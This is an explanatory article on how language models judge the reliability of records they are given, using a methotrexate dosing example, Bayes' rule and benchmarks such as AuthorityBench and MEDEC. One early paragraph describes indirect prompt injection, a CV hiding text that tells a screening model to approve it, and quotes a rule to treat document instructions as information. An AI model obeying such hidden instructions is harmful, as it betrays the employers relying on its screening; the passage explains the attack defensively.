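# Teaching language models to weigh the reliability of records they are given

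## What it means to weigh a record

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. People increasingly ask these models to answer questions using documents such as a patient's chart, a failing server's log, or web search results. A record is any document or data that a model receives as evidence for its answer. Records contain mistakes, go out of date, and are occasionally forged. Weighing a record means estimating how likely its contents are to be true and adjusting the answer accordingly.

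Suppose a nurse asks a model to summarise the medicines of a patient with rheumatoid arthritis, and the chart lists methotrexate once a day, though the usual schedule for this disease is once a week. *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* (2020), a safety notice from the UK's medicines regulator, reports that daily doses can cause blood disorders, ulcers and bleeding in the gut, and in some cases death. The regulator knew of 11 British reports of serious poisoning from accidental daily dosing between 2006 and mid-2020. A European review found that such mistakes arise at every stage of care, including prescribing, dispensing and hospital admission.

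So "daily" may have been written by mistake, or it may be accurate. The patient may have misunderstood the instructions and be taking a tablet every morning, or may have a second illness, since the European Medicines Agency lists daily dosing among the schedules for cancer. A model summarizing the record may pass on a lethal error if it copies "daily", or may hide an overdose at home if it writes "weekly" without mentioning the change.

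### How a record reaches a model

A model gets its general knowledge in training, when a developer has it predict enormous amounts of text and adjusts its internal numbers to improve the predictions. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter round of training on chosen examples, usually to teach a skill or a way of answering. Both are normally over before the nurse types anything. The prompt is the text the model receives when the nurse uses it, including the question, any instructions and the chart.

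A program often picks the documents the model is given. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as a method in which a search step takes documents from a large collection according to how closely they match the question, and the model answers from the question and the documents joined together. A document that matches closely can still be wrong, as when an outdated dosing guide perfectly matches a question about dosing.

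Without the chart, a model would presumably answer that people with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate weekly. This is its prior answer, meaning the answer it gives before it sees the record, together with that answer's probability. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) collected prior answers by asking each question on its own, then asked it again with a document whose key figure had been altered. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document, but the correct figure was 30 mg. With the correct page in its prompt, the model corrected its answer to 30 mg. It also accepted the figure from a page that gave 45 mg, but when the page gave 300 mg, it returned to its original wrong answer of 20 mg.

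Each of those pages created a knowledge conflict, which is a disagreement between a record and what the model learned in training, or between two records. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls the first context-memory conflict and the second inter-context conflict. It also lists intra-memory conflict, in which a model, from its training alone, gives different answers to different wordings of the same question. This third kind also affects how a model weighs a record, because a model that answers "weekly" to one wording and "daily" to another has no firm prior answer to compare with the chart.

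Provenance and reliability are easy to confuse. Provenance is where a record came from: who wrote it, when, and how it was copied. The methotrexate line might come directly from the rheumatologist's letter, or from an admission form that somebody filled in from the patient's memory and that three later notes repeated. Reliability is how likely a source's or record's statements are to be true. One estimates it partly from provenance, but the estimate also depends on the subject. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, remark that Drugs.com deserves more credit on drugs than on films. Relevance is different from both. Pan and colleagues grade documents by "credibility". They start from relevance, mark down old documents, and cap the result at the source's own grade, so a flawless textbook on the wrong disease gets a low grade. That is sensible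 for a search tool, but the grade doesn't measure how likely the textbook is to be right.

A record can also contain a hidden instruction, an attack called indirect prompt injection. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a job applicant whose CV contains invisible text telling the screening model to approve it for interview. Unlike a false entry, which causes harm when the model believes it, a hidden instruction causes harm when the model follows it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has a rule that they should treat instructions inside a document as information, not commands.

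### Bayes' rule as the standard

How far should the word "daily" move the answer? Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a standard to compare any reader with, human or machine. It is easiest to use in log-odds. If something has probability *p*, its odds are *p*/(1−*p*) and its log-odds are the logarithm of that, which is zero at 50%, negative below and positive above. Write *T* for "this patient really takes methotrexate every day" and *E* for the chart entry "daily". Then

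$$\log\frac{P(T\mid E)}{1-P(T\mid E)} \;=\; \log\frac{P(T)}{1-P(T)} \;+\; \log\frac{P(E\mid T)}{P(E\mid \text{not } T)}$$

The left side is the posterior log-odds, the log-odds that *T* is true after reading the chart. It equals the prior log-odds plus the log of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the entry is if *T* is true than if *T* is false.

As an invented example, suppose that one rheumatoid arthritis patient in a thousand really takes the drug daily, and that the chart has "daily" for 99% of those who do and 0.5% of those who do not. The likelihood ratio for a "daily" entry is large, at 0.99/0.005, or 198, and its natural logarithm is 5.29. Adding the prior log-odds of −6.91 gives −1.62, so the probability that a patient with that entry really takes the drug daily is only about 17%.

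Counting patients gives the same result. Among 100,000 such patients, 100 take methotrexate daily, and 99 of their charts have the word "daily". About 500 of the other 99,900 patients' charts also have it, by mistake. Of the roughly 600 charts with "daily", 99 are correct.

A good record can therefore contain an entry that is probably false. The imagined chart is excellent by any ordinary measure, and if it had listed "weekly", a reader could rely on that entry almost completely. But daily use is so rare that even a low error rate produces more false "daily" entries than true ones.

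The conclusion would be the opposite for a patient whose other notes mention a cancer for which daily methotrexate is a serious possibility. The prior might then be 30% (also an invented figure), and the same entry in the same chart would be about 99% likely to be true.

The 17% is not very firm, though, because it depends on an invented prior of 0.1%. *Methotrexate, Oral & Wrong Frequency Dosing Errors*, from the US Food and Drug Administration's drug-safety monitoring programme, the Sentinel Initiative, gives a measured rate of 0.4% for patients who took low-dose methotrexate daily by mistake, based on a check of charts at one large Californian health system. That rate may not hold at other hospitals, but using it as the prior raises the 17% to 44%.

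| Chance of daily use before reading the chart | Prior log-odds | After adding 5.29 | Chance that "daily" is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (invented) | −6.91 | −1.62 | 17% |
| 0.4% (error rate from Sentinel Initiative) | −5.52 | −0.23 | 44% |
| 30% (invented) | −0.85 | 4.44 | 99% |

Small priors are hard to estimate and the result depends heavily on them, so a reader who dismisses a rare entry with great confidence is usually claiming to know more than anyone does. The arithmetic also covers only whether an entry is accurate, and an accurate entry can record the wrong treatment. "Daily" would have been accurate for every patient in that 0.4%, and they all needed a phone call about it.

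### What goes into the likelihood ratio

The figure of 198 packs together two separate facts about the chart. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, pull them apart. For a source that is right with probability *r*, the rational shift in log-odds towards the answer it gives, and away from some alternative, is

$$\log\frac{r}{1-r} \;-\; \log \nu$$

where ν is the share of the source's errors that take this particular form when the alternative is the truth. The invented chart fits *r* = 99% and ν = one half: 1% of charts get the schedule wrong, and half of those mistakes come out as "daily".

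There is a reason to expect that particular mistake. Once-weekly regimens are uncommon, so patients and staff easily take them for daily ones, as *Implementation status of safety measures to prevent errors with non-oncologic methotrexate* (2023) explains. If only one wrong entry in a hundred were "daily", a chart with exactly the same overall error rate would put the entry at 91% instead of 17%. Knowing how often a source errs is thus only half of what a reader needs. The other half is what its errors look like. (The UK regulator advises prescribers to write the day of the week in full, and one can see why that helps whoever reads the chart later: people easily slip from "weekly" to "daily", and hardly ever to "Monday".)

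A reader who doesn't know which mistakes a source tends to make can assume they are spread evenly over the wrong answers. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions with four options, where the shift becomes log(3*r*/(1−*r*)) for a source with accuracy *r*. A source that is right 25% of the time is guessing and should not move the answer. A source that is right less often should push the reader away from the answer it names, but the two small models in the paper's test moved towards that answer even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as zero.

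The prior appears only in the first term of the sum, and Kawada and Kellis stress that the rational shift does not include it. Someone who gives "daily" a low prior because it is rare, and then trusts a chart of known accuracy less because the entry is rare, counts its rarity twice. But if the chart's accuracy is in doubt, a run of odd entries is fair evidence against the whole chart.

A model that presents a chart entry as fact is still taking a position on how reliable the chart is. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) illustrates this with a source that states a probability *s* for an event with two outcomes, such as a coin toss. Bayes' rule gives no answer until the reader assumes something about the source. A reader who takes the statement at its word sets the source's reliability to one, and after that no observation can change the reader's forecast. A model does the same when it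 copies "daily" into the summary without comment. A more cautious reader gives the source a chance *r* of being right and otherwise treats its figure as worthless, with heads and tails equally likely. That reader's forecast is *s* weighted by *r*, plus one half weighted by 1−*r*. If the source gives heads a 90% chance and the reader trusts it at 60%, the forecast is 74%.

### From the source to the answer

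A model has to estimate the 99% and the 0.5% itself. Weighing records takes five steps: judging the source, checking the content, setting the weight, combining the records, and responding.

Judging a record's source means considering where the record came from. Anthropic asks its models to trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and to be sceptical of low-quality websites. Sometimes a person or another program has already judged the record and added a reliability label, a mark in the text that shows how far to trust it. Developers can also try to teach models to consider sources during training, through source-aware training, which shows the model where each text came from or how reliable it is.

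A record's content can reveal an error even when its source is good. Suppose the same chart shows that the pharmacy dispenses four tablets every four weeks, at one tablet a dose. That is enough for a weekly schedule but not a daily one, so a reader can spot the error without knowing who typed the entry.

To set the weight, a model has to turn its judgement of a record into a change of answer. Researchers call it source discernment when the answer changes more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones, and truth discernment when it changes more for claims that bring it closer to the truth. Ashkinaze and colleagues measure both by asking a model a question with a numerical answer, telling it that a named source gives a different figure, and asking again. They then correlate the size of the change with the source's reliability, or with how much closer the claim would bring the answer to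 the truth.

In the olanzapine question, improvement means getting closer to the true dose of 30 mg. GPT-4o's prior answer of 20 mg was off by 10 mg and the page's figure of 45 mg was off by 15 mg, so adopting the page's figure made the answer worse. A figure of 36 mg would also have been false, but adopting it would have brought the answer closer. Both measures are less demanding than Bayes' rule because they are rank correlations. A model could rank every source correctly and get a perfect score on source discernment, yet still move its answers only a tenth as far as it should.

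Testers check whether a model manages these steps by putting a known error into a document, which makes it a corrupted record. They then measure the adoption rate, which is the share of cases in which the model repeats or acts on the false statement. Models have adopted false entries in medical charts. A low adoption rate alone doesn't show that a model weighs records well, because a model that ignored every record would score zero.

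The log likelihood ratios of several records add up. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) states that, for a series of observations, the posterior log-odds equal the prior log-odds plus the sum of each observation's contribution. Suppose a second clinician asks the patient afresh and also writes "daily", with the same likelihood ratio of 198. The first entry left the probability at 17%, and the second raises it to about 97.5%. This holds only if the two entries could have gone wrong independently. If the second clinician copied the first entry, the probability stays at 17%, however many notes repeat that entry.

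The probability does not settle how the model should respond. At 17%, the chart is probably wrong, but a one-in-six chance that a patient is taking a dangerous overdose is far too high to leave out of a summary. The nurse needs to know that the chart lists "daily", that the usual schedule is weekly, and that someone should ask the patient today.

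## What models know about sources

A document usually carries up to four clues to its origin: a name, a web address, a date and an author. A model can compare these only with what it learned in training, so they are most useful for sources that many people have written about. It has probably seen thousands of comments on *The New York Times*. But most of a hospital chart is written by people it has seen no comments on, such as the locum doctor who filled in an admission form.

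A web address can help even when the site is unfamiliar, because only official bodies can register a .gov address and only educational institutions can register a .edu one. But the address identifies who runs the site, and on a social media platform that isn't the person who wrote the post. A date limits what the writer could have known (a 2015 dosing guide can't contain a 2020 warning), but it doesn't show whether anything has changed since. An author's name helps if the model identifies the right person and can recall their record. None of these clues gives the error rates that Bayes' rule requires, so a model has to guess them from reputation.

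### AuthorityBench

*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested how well five open models can rank sources by authority. Three are from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and two are from Meta's Llama 3 family, and all are much smaller than the leading commercial models. The benchmark has three datasets.

| Dataset | Contents | Stand-in for authority | Best rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainAuth | 10,000 web domains | PageRank, from 0 to 9 | 0.75 |
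| EntityAuth | 22,000 basketball players, films and songs | Number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on the item | 0.89 (basketball), 0.90 (films), 0.53 (songs) |
| RAGAuth | 120 yes/no questions, each with ten web pages | None, as it scores the answers | – |

PageRank is Google's method for ranking web pages. A page scores highly if other pages link to it, and links from high-scoring pages count for more. For EntityAuth, the researchers converted the Wikipedia counts to a similar ten-step scale. They made the steps equal in width on a logarithmic scale because a few items have very large counts and most have very small ones.

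The models judged sources one at a time, in pairs, or in lists. For pairs and lists, they either put the sources in order or gave each one a score, and scoring mostly worked better than ordering. The scores were compared with PageRank using a correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, had a correlation of 0.74 or 0.75 whichever way it scored the domains. The method mattered much more for Qwen3-8B, which had a correlation of 0.42 when it scored domains one at a time, 0.67 in a list and 0.71 in pairs. However, ranking ten domains in pairs takes about 35 comparisons, while a list takes a single prompt.

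One would expect a model to judge a website better after seeing some of its text. In lists, the text made things worse. Qwen3-32B's correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.63 and Llama-3-8B's from 0.66 to 0.27. Yao and colleagues conclude that authority is something other than good style, and that several long texts draw a model's attention to surface features. The second explanation fits their numbers better than the first. When Qwen3-32B judged one site at a time, the text made almost no difference, so the trouble seems to lie in handling ten texts at once. And for pairs of sites with nearly equal PageRank, text helped a lot: the same model, when it simply named the more authoritative site, went from 37% right to 73%. (The 37% is worse than tossing a coin, which hints that the model disagrees with PageRank in some systematic way.)

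The RAGAuth questions test whether this knowledge of sources improves answers. The researchers deliberately mixed pages from high- and low-ranking sites on topics such as medicine and current affairs. A model first scored the ten pages, and only the top one, three or five were used to answer the question. Without a filter, the five models answered between 51% and 58% of the questions correctly, barely better than guessing. When they used only the page whose site scored highest for authority, they got between 63% and 77% right. The model that scored authority saw only the ten web addresses. Filtering by relevance to the question often lowered accuracy. Four of the five models did worse with the single most relevant page than with all ten.

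That is a large effect for such a crude filter, but the test favours it. The topics were chosen because low-ranking sites tend to be wrong about them, and such sites were deliberately included. With 120 questions, each percentage is uncertain by roughly eight points either way. The gain is probably real, since it appears in all five models, but its size in ordinary searches is unknown.

### Authority, popularity and reliability

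A source has authority when other people recognise it as knowledgeable. Its popularity is how many people know it or link to it, and its reliability is how often it is right. The three tend to go together, so researchers use one as a stand-in for another, but only reliability belongs in the likelihood ratio.

PageRank and the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover a subject both measure popularity, though PageRank is more refined. The EntityAuth dataset includes songs. A song with pages in sixty languages is famous, but nobody consults it as a source, so a high score on this dataset shows that a model knows what is famous.

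DomainAuth has a related problem. In a subset that Yao and colleagues examined, 34 social media sites have an average PageRank of 6.0, slightly above the 5.7 average of 378 government sites. Spotify has a PageRank of zero. Xinjiang's education department has a PageRank of 2 because few sites link to it, but Qwen3-32B rated it 9. The researchers agree with the model, and surely they are right, so a perfect correlation with PageRank would be a defect. RAGAuth comes closest to measuring reliability because it counts correct answers.

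*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured something broader, the quality of web pages from a user's point of view. The researchers collected 3,996 pages that twelve AI and search systems returned for 100 questions. A language model scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight scales: relevance, factual accuracy, neutrality, freshness, owner accountability, author accountability, domain reputation, and clarity of layout. OpenAI's GPT-5 came first with 89 points out of 100, and a search tool called Tavily came last with 78. (One author works for Gensee, whose own search tool came third.) GPT-5's pages were no more relevant than Google's ordinary results, but they scored much higher on reputation and accountability.

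The factual accuracy scale comes closest to measuring reliability. It gives its top mark to pages that back their claims with primary sources, which is good evidence of reliability but not a count of errors. Freshness had almost no correlation with the other seven scales. Jin and colleagues also report that systems with more factual sources gave more correct answers, but this is weak evidence because it rests on nine systems and 20 questions, while the source marks are averages over all 100 questions. An audit, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), found that four popular AI search engines cite AI-generated pages on politics, health and the environment. Such pages could easily score well on neutrality and layout.

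### How models rate news outlets

Ratings by people who have checked news outlets' work are a better measure of reliability than links. Most of the studies use Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates outlets for political bias and factual reporting. Researchers often call its ratings "expert", though volunteers write them.

In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate news outlets by name. The ratings agreed only moderately with human experts' ratings. The models were more likely to rate popular outlets than obscure ones, and the larger models declined more often. Declining is sensible when a model doesn't know an outlet, so a test that counts only the ratings given won't measure something larger models do well.

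In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) compared three open models' assessments of 27 American and 20 German outlets with those from Media Bias/Fact Check and opinion surveys. They wrote each prompt in two styles and two languages and ran it ten times. The models agreed closely with Media Bias/Fact Check's experts on credibility, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for American outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for German ones. Their agreement with the American public was weak and differed by party, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.44 for Democrats and −0.24 to −0.01 for Republicans.

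This may be a left-leaning bias in the models. But the experts' own ratings also agreed with Democrats' (0.72) and, if anything, disagreed with Republicans' (−0.47, not statistically significant), so a model that copied the experts would show the same skew. Neves and colleagues favour this explanation. Their data cannot show whether the experts are fair, because that would require a count of each outlet's errors.

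These figures are inconsistent with Mixtral having a single ranking of the outlets. The experts' ranking correlates at 0.77 with that of political Independents, and Mixtral's correlates at 0.84 with the experts'. If Mixtral had used the same ranking in both comparisons, its correlation with Independents would mathematically have to be at least 0.30, but the reported figure is 0.08. The likely explanation is that the researchers asked about "factual reporting" for one comparison and trustworthiness for the other, and Mixtral ranked the outlets quite differently under the two wordings. If so, Mixtral's ratings of outlets are less stable than the 0.84 correlation suggests.

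The models may also have memorised the answers. Media Bias/Fact Check is a public website, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS mentioned it or another of the study's rating sources in 1.8% of its explanations. A memorised rating is still useful, but it cannot help with an outlet that nobody has rated. *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh* (Prama and Islam, 2025) gives some idea of how models rate less well-known media. The models agreed with one another (0.72) but only moderately with experts. Models trained on much the same text will share its mistakes, so agreement among three of them is not much stronger evidence about an outlet than one model's rating.

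### What moves a model's judgement

All these studies ask a model for a rating, which may not match how it answers other questions. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan and colleagues gave models a disputed question with two web paragraphs, one supporting yes and one supporting no. They recorded which paragraph the answer sided with, and ran each pair in both orders because order alone can change the answer. They also asked the models directly whether a paragraph was persuasive. The two measures were barely related, so for models of that time, these stated judgments were a poor guide to which paragraph the answer would side with.

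That result is from early 2024, and later models may be more accurate about themselves. It still explains why AuthorityBench's filter is a good design. The program removes low-scoring pages before the model answers, so the rating takes effect whether or not the model would have acted on it.

Wording can also influence the ratings themselves. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) compared three models' ratings with those of professional raters and found that the models associated credibility with particular words. Because reputable outlets also write in a certain way, this correlation doesn't show whether the models responded to a text's style or to the name of its source. Separating the two requires putting the same article under different names.

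Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, tested whether a news outlet's branding affects how credible vision-language models, which take images as well as text, judge it to be. They made screenshots of six invented news articles on dull subjects such as rail transport, and changed only the masthead. For each image, they asked whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source and measured the log-odds of "yes" against "no". In their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, these ranged from +6.3 for *The New York Times* to −4.6 for the *National Enquirer*. Taken literally, those are probabilities of 99.8% and 1% for "yes". A logo with no readable name produced a similar order. So did the name alone, and that order correlated at 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, although with only eight outlets the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1.

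Liao and Cao then looked for the layers where the model forms its verdict. The model has 28 layers, each of which transforms a long list of numbers and passes it on. They ran the model on the same article twice, first under the *Daily Mail* masthead and then under the *Enquirer*'s. One layer at a time, they copied the numbers at the final position of the text from the first run into the second and measured how much of the difference in verdict carried over. In roughly the first 60% of the layers, almost none did. At layer 19, 37% did, by layer 21 the verdict had changed sign, and in the late layers nearly the whole difference carried over. A second family of models, InternVL3, showed the same jump at about the same relative depth.

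This method, called activation patching, shows that the numbers at those layers cause the verdict. Correlations alone could not have shown this. A simple classifier could tell the good brands from the bad at every layer, including the first, just by recognising their names. The experiment swapped only the final position, where the model produces its answer, so it shows only when the judgement arrives there. The model could have retrieved information about the outlet earlier, at the position of the masthead.

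The paper claims that a publication's name affects how credible a model finds a story more than the story's sourcing does. The researchers wrote a well-sourced and a badly sourced version of each story, with the same facts. Badly sourced stories still came out as credible when attributed to a publication with a good reputation (+1.6), while well-sourced stories attributed to one with a poor reputation did not (−1.0). Overall, the name had 1.8 times the influence of the sourcing. The model could still tell the versions apart, since the name made almost no difference when the question was whether the article cited specific sources.

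Liao and Cao call this a reliability failure, but their question was about the *source*, and one badly sourced article is a poor reason to stop considering Reuters a credible news agency. Since the stories were invented, there is also no correct weight to compare with the ratio of 1.8. The ratio varied from 0.4 to 3.4 across seven models. An author's byline did not outweigh the sourcing in any of them, but a bare web address did in four.

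The effect is easy to reduce. Shifting the activations at layer 20 in a "less credible" direction cut it by 41%, and a one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet cut it by 89%. The instruction result is in some tension with work by Khan and colleagues (2026). According to Liao and Cao's summary, that work found that twelve text models still preferred certain sources when explicitly told to ignore them.

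### Looking up an unknown source

*Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) proposes that models should find out who owns an unfamiliar website, as a person can. A media background check is a short text on an outlet's owners, funding, political leaning and failed fact-checks. In Schlichtkrull's preliminary tests, a popular chatbot denied war crimes after relying on Syrian state news, the sort of mistake that information about ownership might prevent.

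His system first has a model write down what it remembers about the outlet. It then runs a fixed set of web searches, extracts passages on topics such as funding and ownership, and has the model add them one by one. To score these checks, he collected 6,709 reports by Media Bias/Fact Check, set 1,000 aside for testing, and excluded the site's own pages from the searches. GPT-3.5 recovered 22.7% of the facts in the human reports from memory and 26.1% with searching. The scoring method is noisy, since even a human report compared with itself gets only 84%, but the checks clearly missed most of the facts.

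Even thin background checks led to answers that readers preferred. Eleven researchers compared answers that GPT-4 had written from a single, possibly untrustworthy page, with and without a background check in the prompt. They preferred the answer with the check 165 times and the one without it 26 times, with 29 ties, and they found the answers with checks less misleading. However, Schlichtkrull did not score the answers against the truth, and readers who work on fact-checking may well like seeing a source criticised.

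Newer models are not much better at checking sources. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) provides a fixed collection of 21,921 web documents on 200 outlets, so that others can repeat the test without paying for searches. Eight models recovered 24% to 30% of the facts in the human-written reports, and using the documents raised that share by at most three percentage points. GPT-5-mini recovered no more than the older models, but it contradicted the human-written reports less often, on about 5% of the facts compared with 7% to 10% for most of the others.

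The checks were weakest for local outlets, where a reader would need them most. Two of the researchers graded a sample by hand, and 71% of the 34 local outlets in it got at most one point out of three for informativeness. One model wrote that there was no public record of *The Jackson Sun*, a local newspaper, failing a fact-check. That is probably true but nearly useless, because a lack of failures counts in an outlet's favour only to the extent that somebody would have noticed them, and fact-checkers seldom look at small local papers.

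A background check is also a record, and the sources it draws on may need checking too. Schlichtkrull admits that this regress has no end, and that a check can only build trust in a source by relying on others the reader already accepts.

### Forged and signed sources

Everything so far assumes that the document comes from the source it names. Anyone can type "Reuters" above a text or paste a logo into an image. Liao and Cao point out that a forger can use a trusted masthead to make weak content look credible, or a distrusted one to discredit good content.

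Forgery limits how much any name can be worth. Suppose a source is right with probability *r*, a fraction *f* of the pages that bear its name are forged, and forged pages are right with probability *q*. The reliability of a page with that name on it is then

$$r' = (1-f)\,r + f\,q$$

With invented figures of 99% for *r*, 5% for *f* and 10% for *q*, the result is about 94.6%. The chance of error rises from 1% to more than 5%, and even a perfectly accurate newspaper would barely improve the result. The 99.8% that Qwen2.5-VL-7B assigned to *The New York Times* is justified only if fewer than one in 500 such screenshots is fake.

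A digital signature can bring *f* close to zero. The publisher's software computes the signature from the exact contents of a file and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If somebody changes a single character, the check fails. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly this file. The reader still has to trust whoever vouches that the key belongs to the newspaper, and a thief who steals the secret key can produce valid signatures.

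The signature does not change *r*. If an admissions clerk mistypes "weekly" as "daily" and the hospital's system signs the form, the signature protects the form from tampering but does not correct the mistake. It also cannot show where the clerk got the information, or whether a genuine dosing guide is out of date. A missing signature proves little as long as most honest sources don't sign their pages.

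A model cannot check a signature by reading the page, because any forger can add the words "signature verified". Ordinary software has to check the signature and pass the result to the model through a channel that the page's author cannot write to.

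## Finding errors inside a record

If a clerk types "daily" instead of "weekly" in a hospital chart, the rest of the chart can sometimes reveal the error, but a signature cannot. Suppose someone asks a model to check this invented chart, and the model doesn't know who wrote it.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1 | Woman aged 68, 61 kg. No known drug allergies. |
| 2 | 4 May: admitted with pneumonia. Penicillin gave her an allergic rash in 2019. |
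| 3 | 5 May: potassium 41 mmol/L. |
| 4 | 5 May: paracetamol 1 g four times a day, 6 g a day in total. |
| 5 | 6 May: sputum grew *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a Gram-negative bacterium. |
| 6 | 3 May: discharged home. |
| 7 | Regular medicine: bisoprolol 2.5 mg every morning. |

A careful reader can find something wrong in lines 1 to 6. Line 7 is also wrong, because the patient takes 5 mg, but nothing in the chart shows the error.

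### Three checks on the content

To find contradictions, a model lists the chart's claims, groups the ones about the same thing, and checks whether all the claims in a group can be true together. Lines 1 and 2 can't both be true. The contradiction doesn't show which one is wrong, but line 2 is more likely to be correct because it gives a drug, a reaction and a year, while people may enter "no known allergies" because nobody asked. Real notes contain errors of this sort. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of three commercial AI scribes, programs that draft consultation notes, described physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls.

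A missing entry is weaker evidence of an error than a contradictory one. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) compares clinical notes with a hospital's data tables and separates claims that the tables contradict from claims that the tables have no data on. If a note mentions a scan that isn't in the tables, another hospital may have done it.

To check a chart against general knowledge, a model picks out statements that would be true of any patient and compares them with what it learned in training. Line 5 fails this check because *Streptococcus pneumoniae* is Gram-positive. Statements about one patient are harder to check, since general knowledge can usually show only that they are unusual, as with daily methotrexate. A general statement may also be true but not apply to the patient. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), on a model that checks AI-written medical answers, gives the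 example of an answer that recommends a statin to a patient with an LDL cholesterol of 195 mg/dL and cites an American guideline that excludes patients above 190. The statin may still be the right treatment, but the guideline doesn't support it.

Checking for impossible values and sequences is mostly arithmetic, and ordinary software can do most of it. A model reads each number with its unit, compares it with what is physically possible, redoes the sums and checks the order of the dates. A normal potassium is around 4 mmol/L and nobody survives 41, so line 3 has probably lost a decimal point. Four doses of 1 g make 4 g, so the total in line 4 is wrong. The discharge in line 6 comes before the admission.

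Passing the check proves little, however. In another example from the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report*, an answer gives a patient's creatine kinase as 204.50 U/L. That was the figure for a different enzyme on the same laboratory report, and the true value was 39.00. Both numbers are possible for creatine kinase, so only a comparison with the report exposes the mix-up. Failing the check can also have an innocent cause. Take an invented log that merges two servers:

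| Time | Server | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07 | B | Request answered |
| 14:02:09 | A | Request sent |

The answer comes before the request, yet both events may have happened exactly as logged, with one clock two seconds out.

### MEDEC

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), from Microsoft and the University of Washington, is the main test of these skills on medical notes. It has 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct or containing exactly one error. The errors concern the diagnosis, the next step in management, the treatment, the choice of drug, or the organism causing an infection.

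Annotators with medical backgrounds made 3,360 of the texts by taking multiple-choice questions from medical exams and writing either the right answer or a wrong one into the patient's story. The other 488 are real notes from three hospital systems in Washington State. Four medical students put errors into half of these, and each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

A model must say whether the text contains an error, identify the sentence with the error, and correct that sentence. Corrections are hard to score because the scoring compares wording. For example, one answer key has "Bruton agammaglobulinemia", but several models wrote "X-linked agammaglobulinemia", another name for the same disease.

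Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, ran newer models on the same test. These are the percentages of texts that each reader classified correctly as having an error or not:

| Reader | Exam texts | Hospital notes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 81.3 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| Doctor 2 | 68.9 | 77.2 | 71.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.5 | 75.0 | 70.2 |
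| o1-preview | 72.9 | 57.6 | 67.5 |
| Grok 4 | 69.4 | 63.7 | 67.4 |
| GPT-5 | 72.0 | 57.6 | 66.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5 | 71.9 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0 | 52.4 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5, improved prompt | 81.6 | 72.9 | 78.5 |

Since 51.3% of the test texts contain an error, a program that flagged every text would be right 51.3% of the time. The doctors read only 569 of the 925 test texts, so their scores are not exactly comparable with the models' scores. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so their results don't show the limits of today's models.

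Models with similar scores can make opposite kinds of mistakes. o1-preview flagged 95% of the erroneous texts but also 62% of the correct ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 63% and 22% respectively (calculated from the published figures). In a hospital, where errors of this kind are presumably much rarer than one note in two, most warnings would be false alarms. If one note in twenty had such an error, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would find 31 of the 50 errors in 1,000 notes and raise about 207 false alarms, so only 13% of its warnings would be right.

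GPT-5's improvement came largely from fewer false alarms. Myles and colleagues had a second copy of the model read the first one's mistakes and the right answers, then rewrite the instructions. The program kept the versions that did best on a separate set of texts. The winning prompt has GPT-5 correct only what is clearly wrong and leave acceptable alternatives alone. It also raised the score on the hospital notes by 15 points, although the rewriting had used only exam texts.

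Some of the errors in MEDEC are arguably errors in medical judgment rather than in the record. One of Ben Abacha and colleagues' prompts includes an example in which a woman has had stiff, painful hands for six weeks. The sentence "Methotrexate is given" counts as the error, and the correction is "Prednisone is given". But if her doctor did give methotrexate, the note accurately records a questionable decision, and a model that changed the sentence would be falsifying her chart.

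Other texts are impossible to judge. *MExAS* (2026), a test of exhaustive searching, reused the exam texts but kept only those about a diagnosis, cause or organism, on the grounds that questions about management and treatment are more open-ended. Of the 531 texts it kept, 48 referred to a missing figure. *MedErrBench* (2026), a newer multilingual benchmark, says that most research in this field relies on MEDEC, which covers only one language and few types of error.

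### Telling a note from its corrected twin

Many of MEDEC's exam texts come in pairs that differ by one sentence. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) used such pairs from MEDEC and two similar benchmarks. A model saw each note separately and scored a point only if it flagged the note with the error and cleared the correct one, so guessing at random between the two answers for each note would score 25% on average.

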